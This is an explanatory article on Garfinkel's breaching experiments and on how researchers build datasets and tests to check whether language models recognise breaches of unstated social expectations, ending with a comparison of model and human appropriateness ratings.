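# Testing whether language models recognise breaches of unstated social expectations

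## What did Garfinkel's breaching experiments show, and what would count as a model recognising a breach?

Background expectancies, a term from the American sociologist Harold Garfinkel (1917–2011), are the assumptions that people take for granted when they make sense of an ordinary situation and act in it. They include how near to stand to someone while talking, how much of a remark to spell out, and whether a grown son asks before he opens the family refrigerator. They overlap with social norms, the shared expectations about behaviour that people uphold by approving and disapproving of one another. But they also include the more basic assumptions that people use to tell what sort of act they are looking at.

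Such assumptions are hard to see while everybody meets them, so Garfinkel had his students violate them on purpose. A breach is an act that violates an expectation the people present share but have not stated, and a breaching experiment stages one so that people's reactions reveal the expectation. Researchers now test whether the output of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, shows any sign that someone in a situation has broken an unstated expectation. The answer depends a good deal on what counts as a sign, and Garfinkel's exercises with people are a good place to start working that out.

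### Asking people what they mean

In *Studies in Ethnomethodology*, Garfinkel (1967) describes asking students to write down a real conversation on the left side of a sheet and, on the right, what they and their partners had understood they were talking about. One student reported a short talk with his wife. He told her that Dana, their four-year-old son, had managed to put a penny in a parking meter without being picked up. She asked whether he had taken Dana to the record store. A stranger would not see how her question was related. In the right-hand column, the student explained that the penny in the meter told her he had stopped the car while Dana was with him. She already knew he had been to the record store, and wanted to know whether he went on the way to the nursery school or on the way back. He answered, "No, to the shoe repair shop," from which she could infer that he had gone to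 the record store before collecting Dana and to the shoe shop afterwards. He said he had bought shoe laces and didn't explain why, because she would remember that he had broken one the other day. She replied that his loafers badly needed new heels, which told him what else he could have had done at the shop.

Garfinkel thought it wrong, or at least badly incomplete, to say that the couple understood each other by drawing on a shared stock of facts. Several of their remarks were vague at first and became definite only through what came next, so each partner had to let a remark pass and wait. They used the facts to interpret the remarks, and the remarks to work out which facts mattered. Garfinkel contrasted this with looking up an expression in a fixed list of possible meanings, which is roughly how a logical proof works. He argued that people refuse to let each other use such a list in ordinary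 talk.

To show that people refuse to clarify commonplace remarks, Garfinkel asked students to start an ordinary conversation with a friend or acquaintance and then insist that the other person explain what they meant by such remarks, without hinting that the request was unusual. Twenty-three students reported 25 such encounters.

In one of them, a friend greeted a student named Ray and asked how his girl friend was feeling. (Garfinkel printed no right-hand column for this exchange, so what each line left unsaid has to be inferred.) The friend didn't say whether he meant her health, her mood or something else. He relied on Ray to know what was worth mentioning, and would presumably have been content with "fine, thanks". Ray asked whether he meant physical or mental. A doctor could sensibly ask that, but a friend who asks it is refusing to use the common knowledge on which the greeting relied.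 The friend repeated his words almost unchanged, in effect claiming they had been clear enough the first time, then shifted the topic from the girl friend to Ray by adding, "What's the matter with you?"

Ray said nothing was the matter and asked for a clearer explanation, as if his friend's sentence had been unclear. The friend dropped the subject and asked how Ray's medical school applications were coming. This was an attempt at repair, which means dealing with trouble in an interaction. The new question left just as much unsaid as the old one (which applications, how much detail, why he was asking), so it gave Ray a second chance to behave normally. Ray asked what he meant by "How are they?" The friend said Ray knew what he meant. Ray said he really didn't, and the friend asked whether he was sick. The question was rude, but the friend was also looking for an excuse for Ray, because if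 Ray were ill, his friend could go on regarding him as somebody who ordinarily understands.

Any response that marks an act as a breach counts as a sanction, and the students collected a wide range. A woman who had mentioned a flat tyre seemed stunned, then answered with hostility that "a flat tire is a flat tire". A husband watching television told his wife to drop dead. One student's fiancée took his questions at face value for the first minute and a half. Then she asked why he was asking them, told him to stop, hid her face behind a magazine and finally refused to speak. A test that gives a model only one turn to respond could miss a delayed reaction like hers.

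### Lodgers and a spoiled game

In another exercise, students spent between fifteen minutes and an hour in their own homes behaving politely and formally, as lodgers would. Unlike the requests for clarification, this behaviour would not have seemed odd to a stranger. According to Quality Research International's *Researching the Real World*, a guide to research methods, 49 students took part and nine of them could not carry it through. The students' families could no longer make sense of what was going on using their normal assumptions. Explaining the exercise afterwards did not always help. One student's sister replied coldly, "Please, no more of these experiments. We're not rats, you know."

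A lodger who asks before taking food from the refrigerator is being polite, but a son who asks his mother in the same words implies that something has changed between them. His request is a breach because it doesn't fit their relationship, so nobody could identify it from the words alone or from a list of polite and impolite acts.

Games make the structure easier to see because most of their rules are explicit. Garfinkel (1963), in *A Conception of, and Experiments with, "Trust" as a Condition of Stable Concerted Actions*, distinguished a game's basic rules, which define what can happen in it, from rules about how to play well. A player expects to follow the basic rules regardless of what she wants, expects them to bind her opponent as they bind her, and expects that her opponent expects the same of her. Garfinkel called these three expectations "constitutive expectancies" and defined trust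 as dealing with other people on the basis of them. Trust in this sense means taking for granted that you and the other person are playing the same game, and has little to do with thinking them honest.

He tested the idea with tic-tac-toe (noughts and crosses). Sixty-seven students played against 253 people, both children and adults of both sexes, from close relatives to strangers. Each student invited the other person to move first, then erased that person's mark, put it in a different square and made his own mark, trying to give no sign that anything was unusual. Afterwards the student wrote a detailed report, and Garfinkel scored each report for surprise, bewilderment, annoyance, laughter, and suspicion or a demand for an explanation.

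The scoring also recorded how people interpreted the move. Some gave up the rules of tic-tac-toe for those of a new game they decided the student was playing. Others gave up the rules without adopting definite new ones, and took the move as a joke, a psychological test or a disguised sexual advance. A third group said that the student was playing tic-tac-toe and cheating. Garfinkel found that the most disturbed players were those who kept the original rules and still tried to see the move as normal. Children between five and eleven stayed bewildered longest, but expressions of distrust were common at every age, however well the player knew the student.

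In a variant, the student answered the opening move by placing his mark on a line of the grid. Some opponents told him not to be silly and to put it in a square, while others asked what he was playing. Garfinkel used such cases to distinguish ambiguous moves from senseless ones. A move is ambiguous if the other player knows the possible moves but cannot tell which of them this is, and senseless if she has no set of possible moves in which to place it.

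### Why people were angry and not just surprised

Ray's friend and many of the others asked some version of "What has got into you?", a question nobody asks about a bus that surprises them by arriving ten minutes early. The third constitutive expectancy largely explains the difference. If I expect you to meet an expectation, and also expect you to know that I expect it, I cannot easily put your failure down to ignorance. Either you have lost an ability that any competent adult has, or you are withholding it for a reason you have not told me. I demand an explanation to find out which. Until I get one, my own standing is also in doubt, because you are treating me as someone who does not make sense.

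Garfinkel argued that the unnoticed features of talk, such as its vagueness and people's readiness to wait for clarity, entitle people to say that they know what they are talking about and that others ought to understand them. One of the victims came close to saying this when he protested that everyone understood his statements and that his friend should be no exception. In *Studies of the Routine Grounds of Everyday Activities*, Garfinkel describes the familiar world of daily life as a moral matter for its members as well as a factual one.

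A rival explanation is that people get angry in proportion to how sacred or important the broken rule is. Garfinkel had some unsystematic evidence against this. When he and his students tried disruptions outside games, a seemingly endless variety of them produced nasty surprises. Examples included standing right up against someone during an otherwise normal chat and saying "hello" at the end of a conversation, which sociologists would not have considered a serious offence. Both led to anxiety, indignation and demands for an explanation, and the student who committed the breach felt hurt too. In the trust paper, Garfinkel therefore conjectured that the decisive factor is the threat to people's sense of what is normally going on.

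The students both staged the breaches and wrote the accounts, often about people they knew well, and Garfinkel chose the clarification excerpts as typical. The tic-tac-toe study is larger and has a scoring scheme, but it also relies on the students' reports of their own games. Garfinkel called his trials demonstrations, which seems right because they make a strong case that unstated social expectations exist and that people hold one another to them. But they are poor evidence of how often a given breach draws a given reaction, which a researcher needs to know to compare models with people.

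### Terms that nobody can list

Garfinkel's chess story suggests that writing the expectations down would not remove the difficulty. When his turn came, he would sometimes swap identical pieces, as a player might swap his two rooks, which left the position unchanged, and then make his move. His opponents were flustered and tried to stop him. They were unsure whether the manoeuvre was illegal but declared it illegal anyway. They told him he was spoiling the game, and before the next one they made him promise not to do anything this time. He asked them to show him where the rules forbade it and pointed out that it did not affect his chances of winning. They still objected, though they could not explain, even to their own satisfaction, what was wrong. One said it reminded him of the Harlem Globetrotters, the exhibition basketball team, whose basketball he had never considered the real thing.

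A rule against swapping pieces would prevent that trick but not others. Garfinkel reported that he had found no game whose stated rules covered every problem that might come up, or that a person with a little ingenuity could create. He concluded that any list of rules seems to end with an unwritten "et cetera", known as the et cetera clause. Every agreement includes unstated terms that the parties could not state in full but still hold each other to.

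This has two consequences for anyone who builds a test. First, any collection of norms is only a sample, so a program that had learned every entry might still miss a breach that the collection doesn't cover. Second, a person can recognise a breach without being able to name the rule. The chess players noticed that the rooks had been swapped, even though they had no rule to cite.

### What a language model does with a prompt

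A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Developers train it on an enormous amount of text. At each position, the training procedure compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually came next, then adjusts the model's internal numbers, or parameters, to make that token slightly more probable. Training therefore lowers the average of −log p(next token | preceding tokens). To write, the program selects a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again. Because the selection usually involves some chance, the same input can give different answers, so careful testers run each item more than once.

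A second stage of training turns this text predictor into an assistant. Developers show the model examples of good answers, then reward outputs that human raters or automatic checks score highly. This training makes assistants inclined to follow instructions and answer whatever they are asked. It may well lead a model that receives Ray's question, "physical or mental?", to pick one and reply in good faith, as the fiancée did for the first ninety seconds.

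The prompt is everything the model receives before it answers. It may contain standing instructions from a developer, the conversation so far, a document, a question and, for many current models, pictures. Many models also write out intermediate reasoning before the final answer, and some testers read it. Apart from what training has left in its parameters, the model has only the prompt to work from. It did not see the husband break his shoe lace, so a tester has to write down some of the background that friends would already know. The more of it she writes down, the less of the expectation remains unstated. Every test of this kind therefore needs a prompt that gives enough background for a person to work out the answer without giving the answer away.

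Published material brings a further complication. Garfinkel's transcripts have been in print since the 1960s, and a model that comments shrewdly on the flat tyre may be repeating a textbook. New situations are safer. (Garfinkel himself studied people's exchanges with two early conversation programs, ELIZA and LYRIC, in the late 1960s, but those worked on quite different principles.)

### Four kinds of recognition

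Garfinkel limited his problem to events that people could observe, leaving out what went on in their heads. The same restriction suits a model. We can examine what shows up in its outputs without first settling the separate dispute over whether a program trained on text can have the background understanding that people have. But "recognise" still covers at least four abilities, and we learn little about the others by testing one.

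Labelling a breach when asked is the easiest form of recognition to measure. The tester describes an act, asks the model whether it is rude or how fitting it is on a scale, and compares the answer with people's. The question makes the breach much easier to recognise, since it signals that the act may be improper and directs the model to the relevant part of the situation.

To test whether a model notices a breach unasked, the tester gives it another task and doesn't mention norms in the prompt. The breach must then affect the model's output without any cue. Because a model might flag everything, a good test includes control items that match the breach items but contain no breach. Silence is weak evidence that the model missed the breach. People often notice a breach and tactfully ignore it, and a model may keep to its assigned task for a similar reason, or at least with a similar result.

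Whether a model reacts as people would depends on what it does as a participant. In Garfinkel's exercises, people demanded explanations, changed the subject, joked, made accusations, and went silent. There is seldom one right response, so a test has to compare the model's responses with the range of responses people give in the same position. A model that gave a short lecture on etiquette every time would have noticed the breach, but it would not be reacting as people did in Garfinkel's tic-tac-toe exercise.

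Finally, a model may commit the breach itself. It must then be able to work out from other people's sanctions, which may be no more than a curt reply, that something went wrong and what it was, and correct it without instruction. Ray's friend gave him such a chance by changing the subject.

A model can recognise a breach in one test and miss it in another, as an invented case illustrates. Five colleagues are arranging a leaving party in a group chat. Priya writes that her father died last night. Tom replies by asking whether she can still bring the projector. A tester gives a model this transcript and asks whether Tom's message was appropriate. The model says it was not, and explains that Tom should have offered his condolences and found a projector elsewhere. In a fresh session, the tester asks the same model to list who is bringing what, and it writes "Priya: projector" without querying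 it. The tester then makes the model a member of the chat, and after Tom's message it writes that it is glad the equipment is sorted out. In the last version, the model itself has sent the message about the projector. One colleague answers "Wow", and another says he will bring his own projector. The model thanks him and asks Priya whether she has the right cable.

One model could produce all four outputs. The first prompt calls for a judgement about manners, and much of the text that models train on consists of such judgements. The other three call for a list or the next message in a chat about logistics, and each output is a plausible continuation. Garfinkel's chess opponents showed nearly the opposite pattern. They objected immediately and demanded that he promise to behave better, but could not say what rule he had broken.

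## How do researchers turn unwritten expectations into test data?

Suppose Daniel is having dinner with his parents and sister when his phone rings, and he takes the call at the table. Many people would find this mildly rude. Others would want to know who was calling before they judged him, and in some families nobody would notice. To test a model on this case, a researcher has to describe it in words and turn those reactions into a label that counts as the correct answer. Researchers have done this in different ways for the main datasets, so the same phone call could be labelled a breach in one, a breach only in some circumstances in another, and no breach at all in a third.

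### Rules for a five-year-old

*Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020) starts from 104,000 one-sentence situations. About 32,000 are titles of posts on the Reddit forum r/confessions, and 30,000 come from r/AmITheAsshole, where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. Another 12,000 are headlines from the advice column Dear Abby. The remaining 30,000 are sentences from ROCStories, a collection of short stories about everyday events. These are generally less contentious than the others.

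Forbes and colleagues paid online workers to read descriptions of situations and write one to five rules of thumb for each, with every rule pairing a judgement with an action. For "Taking a phone call during a family dinner", a worker might write "It's rude to take phone calls during a family meal" and "It's okay to answer the phone if it could be an emergency". The workers were told to explain the basics of acceptable conduct as they would to a five-year-old. Each rule had to make sense to someone who had not seen the situation, and it had to cover other cases while still saying something specific. "It's rude to answer your phone during Sunday's lasagne" would be too narrow, and "It's rude to be inconsiderate" too vague. The workers produced 292,000 rules, about 260,000 of them unique.

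A worker then breaks each rule down into twelve attributes. For Daniel's phone call, she would record how good or bad the action is according to the rule (on a five-step scale from very bad to very good), what share of people would probably agree, how much cultural pressure she feels about it, and whether it is legal where she lives. Other attributes cover the kind of moral concern involved and whether anyone in the situation is actually doing the action described. She would probably label the call as bad and legal, the rule as a common belief, and the cultural pressure as moderate. To make a test item, a researcher hides one of these labels and has a model predict it.

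A label such as "bad, and most people would agree" can come from one person's rule and one person's guess rather than a poll. When a worker marks how bad an action is, she records the rule writer's verdict, even if she disagrees with it. She can signal her disagreement only by lowering her estimate of how many people would agree, which is itself a guess. Only one worker labels most rules.

The 137 workers had all passed a paid qualification round. 89% identified as white, and 94% had spent at least ten years in the United States. Forbes and colleagues gave each of 400 rules to 50 workers and found, for example, that women and people in more urban areas expected wider agreement with the rules. They did not publish an overall coefficient of agreement between workers, although those 400 rules would have suited one well.

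They also trained language models on the data, including GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019. Given a new situation, it wrote rules that human raters scored at about 2.6 out of 3 for relevance. It was much worse at conveying how strongly people feel about a situation. When it had to describe an action that carried a specified degree of cultural pressure, its match with the raters' reading was only 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1.

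### What changes if Daniel is a surgeon

For *NormBank*, Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) reversed the procedure by giving workers a setting and a behaviour and having them supply circumstances in which the behaviour would be expected, okay or unexpected. The dataset has 129 settings, such as a bus or a lift. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, generated the roles people might have in each setting and what they might do there. Workers chose other circumstances from menus or typed in their own.

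Each entry in this format consists of a setting *s*, a behaviour *b*, a set of constraints *C* and a label. For example, answering the phone at dinner might be labelled expected if Daniel's role is "surgeon on call", okay if the family is eating in front of the television, and unexpected if his mother is telling everyone about her diagnosis. Adding a constraint to *C* can change the label. Logicians call reasoning non-monotonic when an added fact can overturn a conclusion that held without it. In an example from Ziems and colleagues, a waiter may drink soda, and people may generally drink soda while working, but a waiter may not drink soda while waiting on tables. A model must therefore consider the constraints together rather than judge each one separately and add up the results.

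NormBank contains 155,423 norms covering 70,215 situations, with an average of 2.63 constraints per norm. (Its designers named their hierarchy of constraints SCENE. It has nothing to do with *SCENE* (2026), a later test of models in group chats.)

The labels do not separate improper behaviour from behaviour that is merely unlikely. A behaviour counts as expected if duty requires it or if it is very likely, and as unexpected if it is taboo or very unlikely. A bus that arrives ten minutes early and a player who erases his opponent's mark at tic-tac-toe would both be unexpected, yet only the player has broken an expectation that people hold him to. Ziems and colleagues chose this neutral wording on purpose, to describe behaviour without prescribing it, but a test of breaches mainly needs to distinguish the improper from the unlikely.

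Ziems and colleagues had outside judges assess a sample of the situations instead of calculating a coefficient of agreement, because the task was creative and two good workers might well invent different circumstances. The judges found that the constraints could all be true together in 82.5% of situations, but rated only 55% as correct, meaning that the circumstances led to the stated label. A later version of GPT-3, given the same kind of task, reached 61% on correctness. Ziems and colleagues attribute the disagreements to differences in the annotators' backgrounds. For example, one annotator marked honouring one's ancestors as normal for Cambodians at Cambodian New Year, while another, unfamiliar with the custom, marked it as unexpected.

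After training, RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, reproduced 75.4% of NormBank's labels for combinations of setting and behaviour that were not in the training data. This figure can't be strictly compared with the percentage of situations that outside judges endorsed, because the two measure different things. But if a model matches the labels more often than outside judges endorse the situations, it has probably learned some of this group of workers' habits as well as the norms.

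### Answers from the school curriculum

Researchers can also deal with disagreement by using questions that already have official answers. Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Social Norms of Large Language Models*, collected 12,383 multiple-choice questions on 402 skills from IXL, an American website for school pupils. They used no annotators because they took the correct answers from the site's answer key.

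Daniel's phone call hardly fits this format. One of the published sample questions is "Which is an example of a law?", and one of the wrong answers is "You must clean the dishes". "No phones at the table" could be another. The pupil would need to know that house rules are not laws, but would not need to notice that Daniel had been rude. Language arts account for 10,068 of the questions, including some about telling facts from opinions. The other 2,315 come from social studies, which covers history, geography and economics. Yuan and colleagues count all of this as social norms, which they define broadly to include laws, history and communication.

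GPT-3.5-Turbo, a model behind early versions of ChatGPT, averaged 89.4% across the two subjects, and Meta's LLaMA2-70B-Chat averaged 84.2%, compared with 38.4% for random guessing. Yuan and colleagues also built a system that could search Wikipedia, reason step by step and use a calculator for questions such as working out the year of an event. This raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's score to 91.0%. They describe the system as on a par with elementary pupils, but their human benchmark is a score of 90 on IXL's own scale, which the site treats as mastery of a skill, rather than the average score of children who took the same test.

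The questions may be a fair test of what schools teach, but schools teach it because pupils do not simply pick it up. People learn background expectancies without lessons, so a high score on this benchmark is very weak evidence that a model can recognise breaches of them.

### An early detector, step by step

In *AI for identifying social norm violation*, Neuman and Cohen (2023) aimed to build a program that would detect violations. DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded the work as part of a programme on understanding other cultures. They reasoned that norms are too numerous and too local to list, but that people who break one tend to feel one of a few emotions, such as shame, guilt or embarrassment. A program that could detect those emotions in a text might not need a list of norms.

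Neuman and Cohen mainly used zero-shot classification, in which a trained language model estimates how well a text supports each of several labels without having been trained on those specific labels. Given "I had a car accident" and the labels "good" and "bad", the classifier assigned "bad" a probability of 0.823. They first tried it on 25 short scenarios that people had already rated for five emotions. The classifier's top choice matched the raters' top choice in 64% of cases, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

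Next they needed categories of norms. They took nearly 5,000 situations labelled embarrassment, shame or guilt from EmpatheticDialogues, a collection of conversations with emotion labels. They placed each situation in a scripted dialogue and had GPT-3 fill the gaps. For Daniel's dinner, the script would have had him say that he took a call and felt guilty. GPT-3 would have supplied the reason and then completed the sentence "The social norm that I violated is". Neuman read a sample of 300 results and sorted the norms into ten groups: competence, politeness, trust, discipline, caring, agreeableness, success, conformity, decency and loyalty.

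These ten groups are kinds of norm, although a publicity text from Ben-Gurion University calls them social emotions. The system measured ten emotions separately. The list of norms is also rather broad, because someone who fails at something may well be embarrassed without having breached any expectation about how to treat other people. The example in Neuman and Cohen's script is a man ashamed of losing a fight.

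Each norm became a pair of opposite labels. A text's politeness score, for instance, is P(polite) − P(impolite), so a negative score suggests a violation. Each text had 22 scores in total, including the norm scores, the ten emotion scores, a general sentiment score and a good-versus-bad score.

Neuman and Cohen then used automatic rule discovery, which searches a very large number of short formulas for those that best separate two classes of text. They treated 4,731 situations of guilt, shame or embarrassment as violations and 3,621 situations of pride or gratitude as conformity. A typical formula was 2.44 × shame + 1.69 × guilt. The formulas averaged 94% accuracy on situations held back from the search, and none of them used the norm scores. The labels "guilt" and "shame" had defined the violations, so a formula that adds up guilt and shame largely recovers those labels, which makes the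 accuracy less impressive.

Neuman and Cohen ran the real tests on other data. The first used *Moral Stories* (Emelin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2020), for which workers wrote 12,000 short stories about a person pursuing a goal in two ways, one that respects a norm and one that violates it. For example, a story might have Daniel, who is waiting to hear about a job, either let the call go to voicemail during a meal and ring back afterwards, or answer it and talk through the main course. Neuman and Cohen gave their system the 24,000 actions without the rest of the stories. For the second test, they used Social Chemistry 101, taking 5,934 actions that workers had marked as illegal and the same number of legal ones, matched on the type of moral concern and other features.

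| Input to the final classifier | Accuracy on Moral Stories | Accuracy on Social Chemistry 101 |
|---|---|---|
| None (guessing) | 50% | 50% |
| One formula, average of seven | 68% | 76% |
| Seven formulas together | not reported | 82% |
| All 22 scores | 78% | 89% |

The final classifier was a decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of thresholds. Neuman and Cohen fitted it to part of each test set and scored it on the rest, so it had learned from labels in the same dataset. The 89% accuracy may also be slightly too high. Neuman and Cohen report that 87% of the actions the system flagged were illegal and that it flagged 84% of the illegal ones. With two classes of equal size, those figures imply an accuracy of about 86%.

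A larger problem is that the second test counts legal behaviour as conforming. Taking a phone call at dinner is legal, so Daniel would have counted as conforming, and a detector that flagged him as rude would have been marked wrong. In *Social psychology*, a commentary on the work, Marmolejo-Ramos and Tejada (2023) saw potential for it to recognise "tricky social faux pas". A faux pas is a remark that hurts or embarrasses someone because the speaker did not know or had forgotten a relevant fact, and neither test set was designed to contain any. The two sets are also not fully independent, because the norms used to prompt the Moral Stories came from Social Chemistry 101.

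Neuman and Cohen said repeatedly that they wanted simple, readable rules rather than the best score. Emelin and colleagues had already done somewhat better in 2020. After training on some of the stories, RoBERTa classified between 79% and 84% of actions correctly without any context, though on different divisions of the data. No later model seems to have a published score on exactly the items Neuman and Cohen used.

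### Giving the expectation away

Emelin and colleagues also measured how much a written norm helps a model. With the norm added to the action, RoBERTa's accuracy rose to between 87% and 92%. Adding the situation and the person's intention raised it to between 90% and 93%. Accuracy reached 99% when the model also received the action's consequence, because workers had tended to give bad actions bad outcomes. For example, if Daniel's mother leaves the table in tears, a model can work out that the phone call was the wrong choice without knowing how people are expected to behave at dinner.

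A dataset that prints the norm next to the act tests whether a model can apply a rule. That is a useful skill, but it differs from what people do in social situations, where they have to supply the expectation themselves without being told that there is one. Removing the norm doesn't entirely solve the problem, because the wording of the action can also give the answer away. Emelin and colleagues told workers to avoid loaded words such as "steal", yet RoBERTa still did worst on stories without the words most typical of good or bad actions.

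Some expectations may never reach the dataset. People post on r/AmITheAsshole about things they consider worth arguing over, such as a phone at the dinner table. Asking workers to write for a five-year-old and including ordinary stories were sensible attempts to capture more basic expectations. But adults teach children only some of what they expect of them. They tell a child not to interrupt, but hardly ever tell her not to ask her uncle what he means by "hello". If Daniel answered the phone, said nothing for ten minutes and went on eating with it pressed to his ear, his family would certainly ask what he was doing, but it is hard to imagine a worker thinking of the rule he had broken. GPT-3's suggestions for NormBank, some of them in response to prompts for unexpected behaviour, probably widened the range. However, GPT-3 learned from what people write, and people seldom write down expectations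 they consider obvious.

### Whose dinner table?

For *NLPositionality*, Santy, Liang and colleagues (2023) asked 612 volunteers from many countries to re-rate 300 actions from Social Chemistry 101. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ, where *D*ₒ is the observed disagreement and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Alpha was 0.51 among people who had lived longest in English-speaking countries and 0.20 among those from African and Islamic countries. Women agreed with one another more (0.55) than men did (0.45). The researchers chose items that might divide opinion, so agreement on the whole dataset is presumably higher.

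Some of the disagreement is between demographic groups. Men rated "telling a woman what to do" −0.38 on average, close to "okay", while women rated it −1.33, which counts as bad. The dataset's original labels correlated at 0.76 with the average ratings of people from English-speaking countries and at 0.54 with those of people from African and Islamic countries, although that group supplied only 316 ratings.

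GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, showed a similar pattern on the same items, with correlations of 0.74 and 0.47. These results are the closest thing to a later model's score on Social Chemistry 101. They suggest that by 2023 a general-purpose model could match English-speaking raters about as closely as the dataset's own labels did. But a single accuracy figure can mislead because opinion is so divided. If a third of people see nothing wrong with Daniel's phone call, a model that agrees with them has not necessarily made a mistake. People may also see no breach in a scenario that researchers wrote as one. The raters in *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026) found only 78% of its situations socially inappropriate.

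### How much context can constraints recover?

Ziems and colleagues, who designed NormBank, have a reasonable reply to much of this criticism. They argue that models that ignore context altogether may be at least as hazardous as models trained on data like theirs. Their example is Delphi, an earlier system trained on Social Chemistry 101 and similar collections, which judged yelling, heavy breathing and questions about someone's sex life to be inappropriate. NormBank includes situations where each is acceptable, such as yelling on a roller coaster, breathing heavily on a run and a doctor asking the questions during a check-up. The designers also treat disagreement among annotators as information, and published the annotators' answers to surveys about their politics and moral views along with the data.

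Forbes and colleagues use several rules for one situation. For "Punching a friend who stole from me", these include rules against injuring people and against stealing, and a rule that it is okay to want revenge. Daniel's dinner could likewise have one rule from his mother's point of view and one from the caller's. According to *Towards Explaining Subjective Ground of Individuals on Social Media* (2022), however, many situations from r/AmITheAsshole have only a few rules, which mostly support one side. The researchers created opposing rules by replacing judgement words with their opposites, such as "it's rude" with "it's okay". This supplies the other verdict but not the reasons people have for holding it.

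Constraints on setting and role capture more than a list of polite and impolite acts can. Such a list would miss the breach committed by Garfinkel's lodgers, but NormBank's format can at least sketch it by recording the setting as a home, the role as "son", the behaviour as asking permission to open the refrigerator, and the label as "unexpected". However, the menus often lacked the detail that matters most in a case like Daniel's, which is what else a person was doing at the time. Workers who wanted to specify this had to type in their own answer in 59% of cases. Ziems and colleagues accept that some situations cannot reasonably be expressed as a set of constraints. The couple who talked about the penny in the parking meter would be a good example, since the meaning of each remark depended on the remarks around it and on what the two of them already knew.

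Somebody also has to decide which entry applies. In a *NormAct* (2026) experiment, a program retrieved five NormBank entries as hints for a model planning a task, and nobody independently checked whether they were relevant. When Daniel's phone rings, he is a son, a brother, an adult, an employee and perhaps a surgeon, and there may be entries for each. To choose between them, a model would need to know which facts about him matter at this dinner, which is much of what the entries were supposed to provide.

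## How closely do models match people's judgements of everyday acts?

A researcher who labels Daniel's phone call has to decide whether it was a breach. If she instead asks people for an appropriateness rating, a number on a scale for how fitting an act is in a given situation, she can record that most find the call slightly rude and a few find it outrageous. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) compared language models with individual Americans on ratings of this kind, including one for talking on the phone at a family dinner. All four models came closer to the average rating than at least 96% of the people did. The models are accurate, but the people had a different task, which could account for much of the gap.

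### 555 combinations

Strimling and colleagues paired each of 37 behaviours with each of 15 situations, a method taken from a 1974 study by Price and Bouffard. The behaviours include reading, laughing, flirting, belching and fighting, and the situations include a church, a bus, a job interview and one's own room. Because every behaviour is paired with every situation, the list includes combinations that nobody would bother to write a rule about, such as doing a jigsaw puzzle in a lift. Norm datasets tend to miss expectations of that sort. However, the scenarios contain little detail and leave out how the people know one another, so they can't cover breaches that depend on relationships, such as those in Garfinkel's lodger experiment.

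In January 2023, 555 people in the United States each rated 50 of the 555 scenarios from 0, extremely inappropriate, to 9, extremely appropriate. The researchers recruited them through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and aimed for a balance of gender, age, politics and education. They report about 40 ratings per scenario, with a median standard error of 0.32. The standard error indicates how far a scenario's average rating is likely to be from the average the whole population would give.

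The models received a different prompt, which asked them to imagine that a number of people from the United States had rated the scenario and to estimate the average rating to two decimal places, without comment. It also explained how to read the phrases. For example, "writing on a bus" meant writing while riding the bus, not writing on its surface. Strimling and colleagues gave each model each scenario five times and averaged the answers. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in May 2025, and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in August 2025.

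Strimling and colleagues measured accuracy in two ways. One measure, R², is the share of the variation in people's average ratings that a model's estimates account for. It was 0.89 for GPT-4.5, and in the second study it ranged from 0.82 for Claude Sonnet 4 to 0.91 for GPT-5. The other measure, mean absolute error, is the average distance between a model's estimates and people's average ratings, in points on the scale. They also calculated this error for each person, using the scenarios that person had rated, and counted how many people had a larger error than the model.

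| Model | Mean absolute error | People with a larger error | The same, with the model's estimates rounded to whole numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

GPT-5 has the best R² but only the third-best error, which is possible because R² is not affected by a consistent shift or stretch in the ratings. If a model rated every act one point too high, its R² would be perfect and its error would be 1. GPT-5 therefore ordered the acts better than GPT-4.5 did, but its ratings were less accurate. Claude Sonnet 4's answers were unusual in clustering at a few values, such as 2.35 and 7.85.

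GPT-4.5's error of 0.68 is small. Only about 40 people rated each scenario, so their averages are slightly off, and even somebody who knew the true national average would show an error of about 0.26. GPT-4.5's error is less than three times that.

R² is easier to overrate. Anybody can tell that fighting in church is worse than eating in the park, and a list with many contrasts like this one rewards a model for fairly coarse knowledge. Consider a formula that gives each behaviour one fixed score and each situation another, and adds them:

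rating ≈ *a*(behaviour) + *b*(situation)

The formula could capture that belching is generally worse than reading and that a church is stricter than a park, but not that singing suits a church better than a classroom, because that depends on the combination of act and place. Strimling and colleagues did not report how well such a formula would do, so it is hard to know how much of the 0.89 reflects knowledge of particular combinations, though their list of the largest errors gives some idea.

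### Reading in church and mumbling at the cinema

Strimling and colleagues listed the ten scenarios on which GPT-4.5's estimates were furthest from people's average judgements, then looked up the other models' errors on the same ten. Adding a model's error on a scenario to the people's average gives that model's estimate. The table includes six of the ten scenarios.

| Scenario | People | GPT-4.5 | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
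|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave to a friend in one's own room | 7.7 | 3.0 | 8.9 | 7.9 | 8.4 |
| Read in church | 6.4 | 2.7 | 8.1 | 2.4 | 4.9 |
| Read in class | 7.9 | 5.3 | 7.7 | 2.2 | 3.0 |
| Run at a football game | 4.6 | 7.8 | 5.7 | 7.9 | 6.5 |
| Kiss at the movies | 4.6 | 7.4 | 7.5 | 6.8 | 6.1 |
| Mumble at the movies | 4.0 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 1.0 |

None of the other models made GPT-4.5's largest error, which was on waving to a friend in one's own room. Their judgements of this act were close to people's or slightly too generous.

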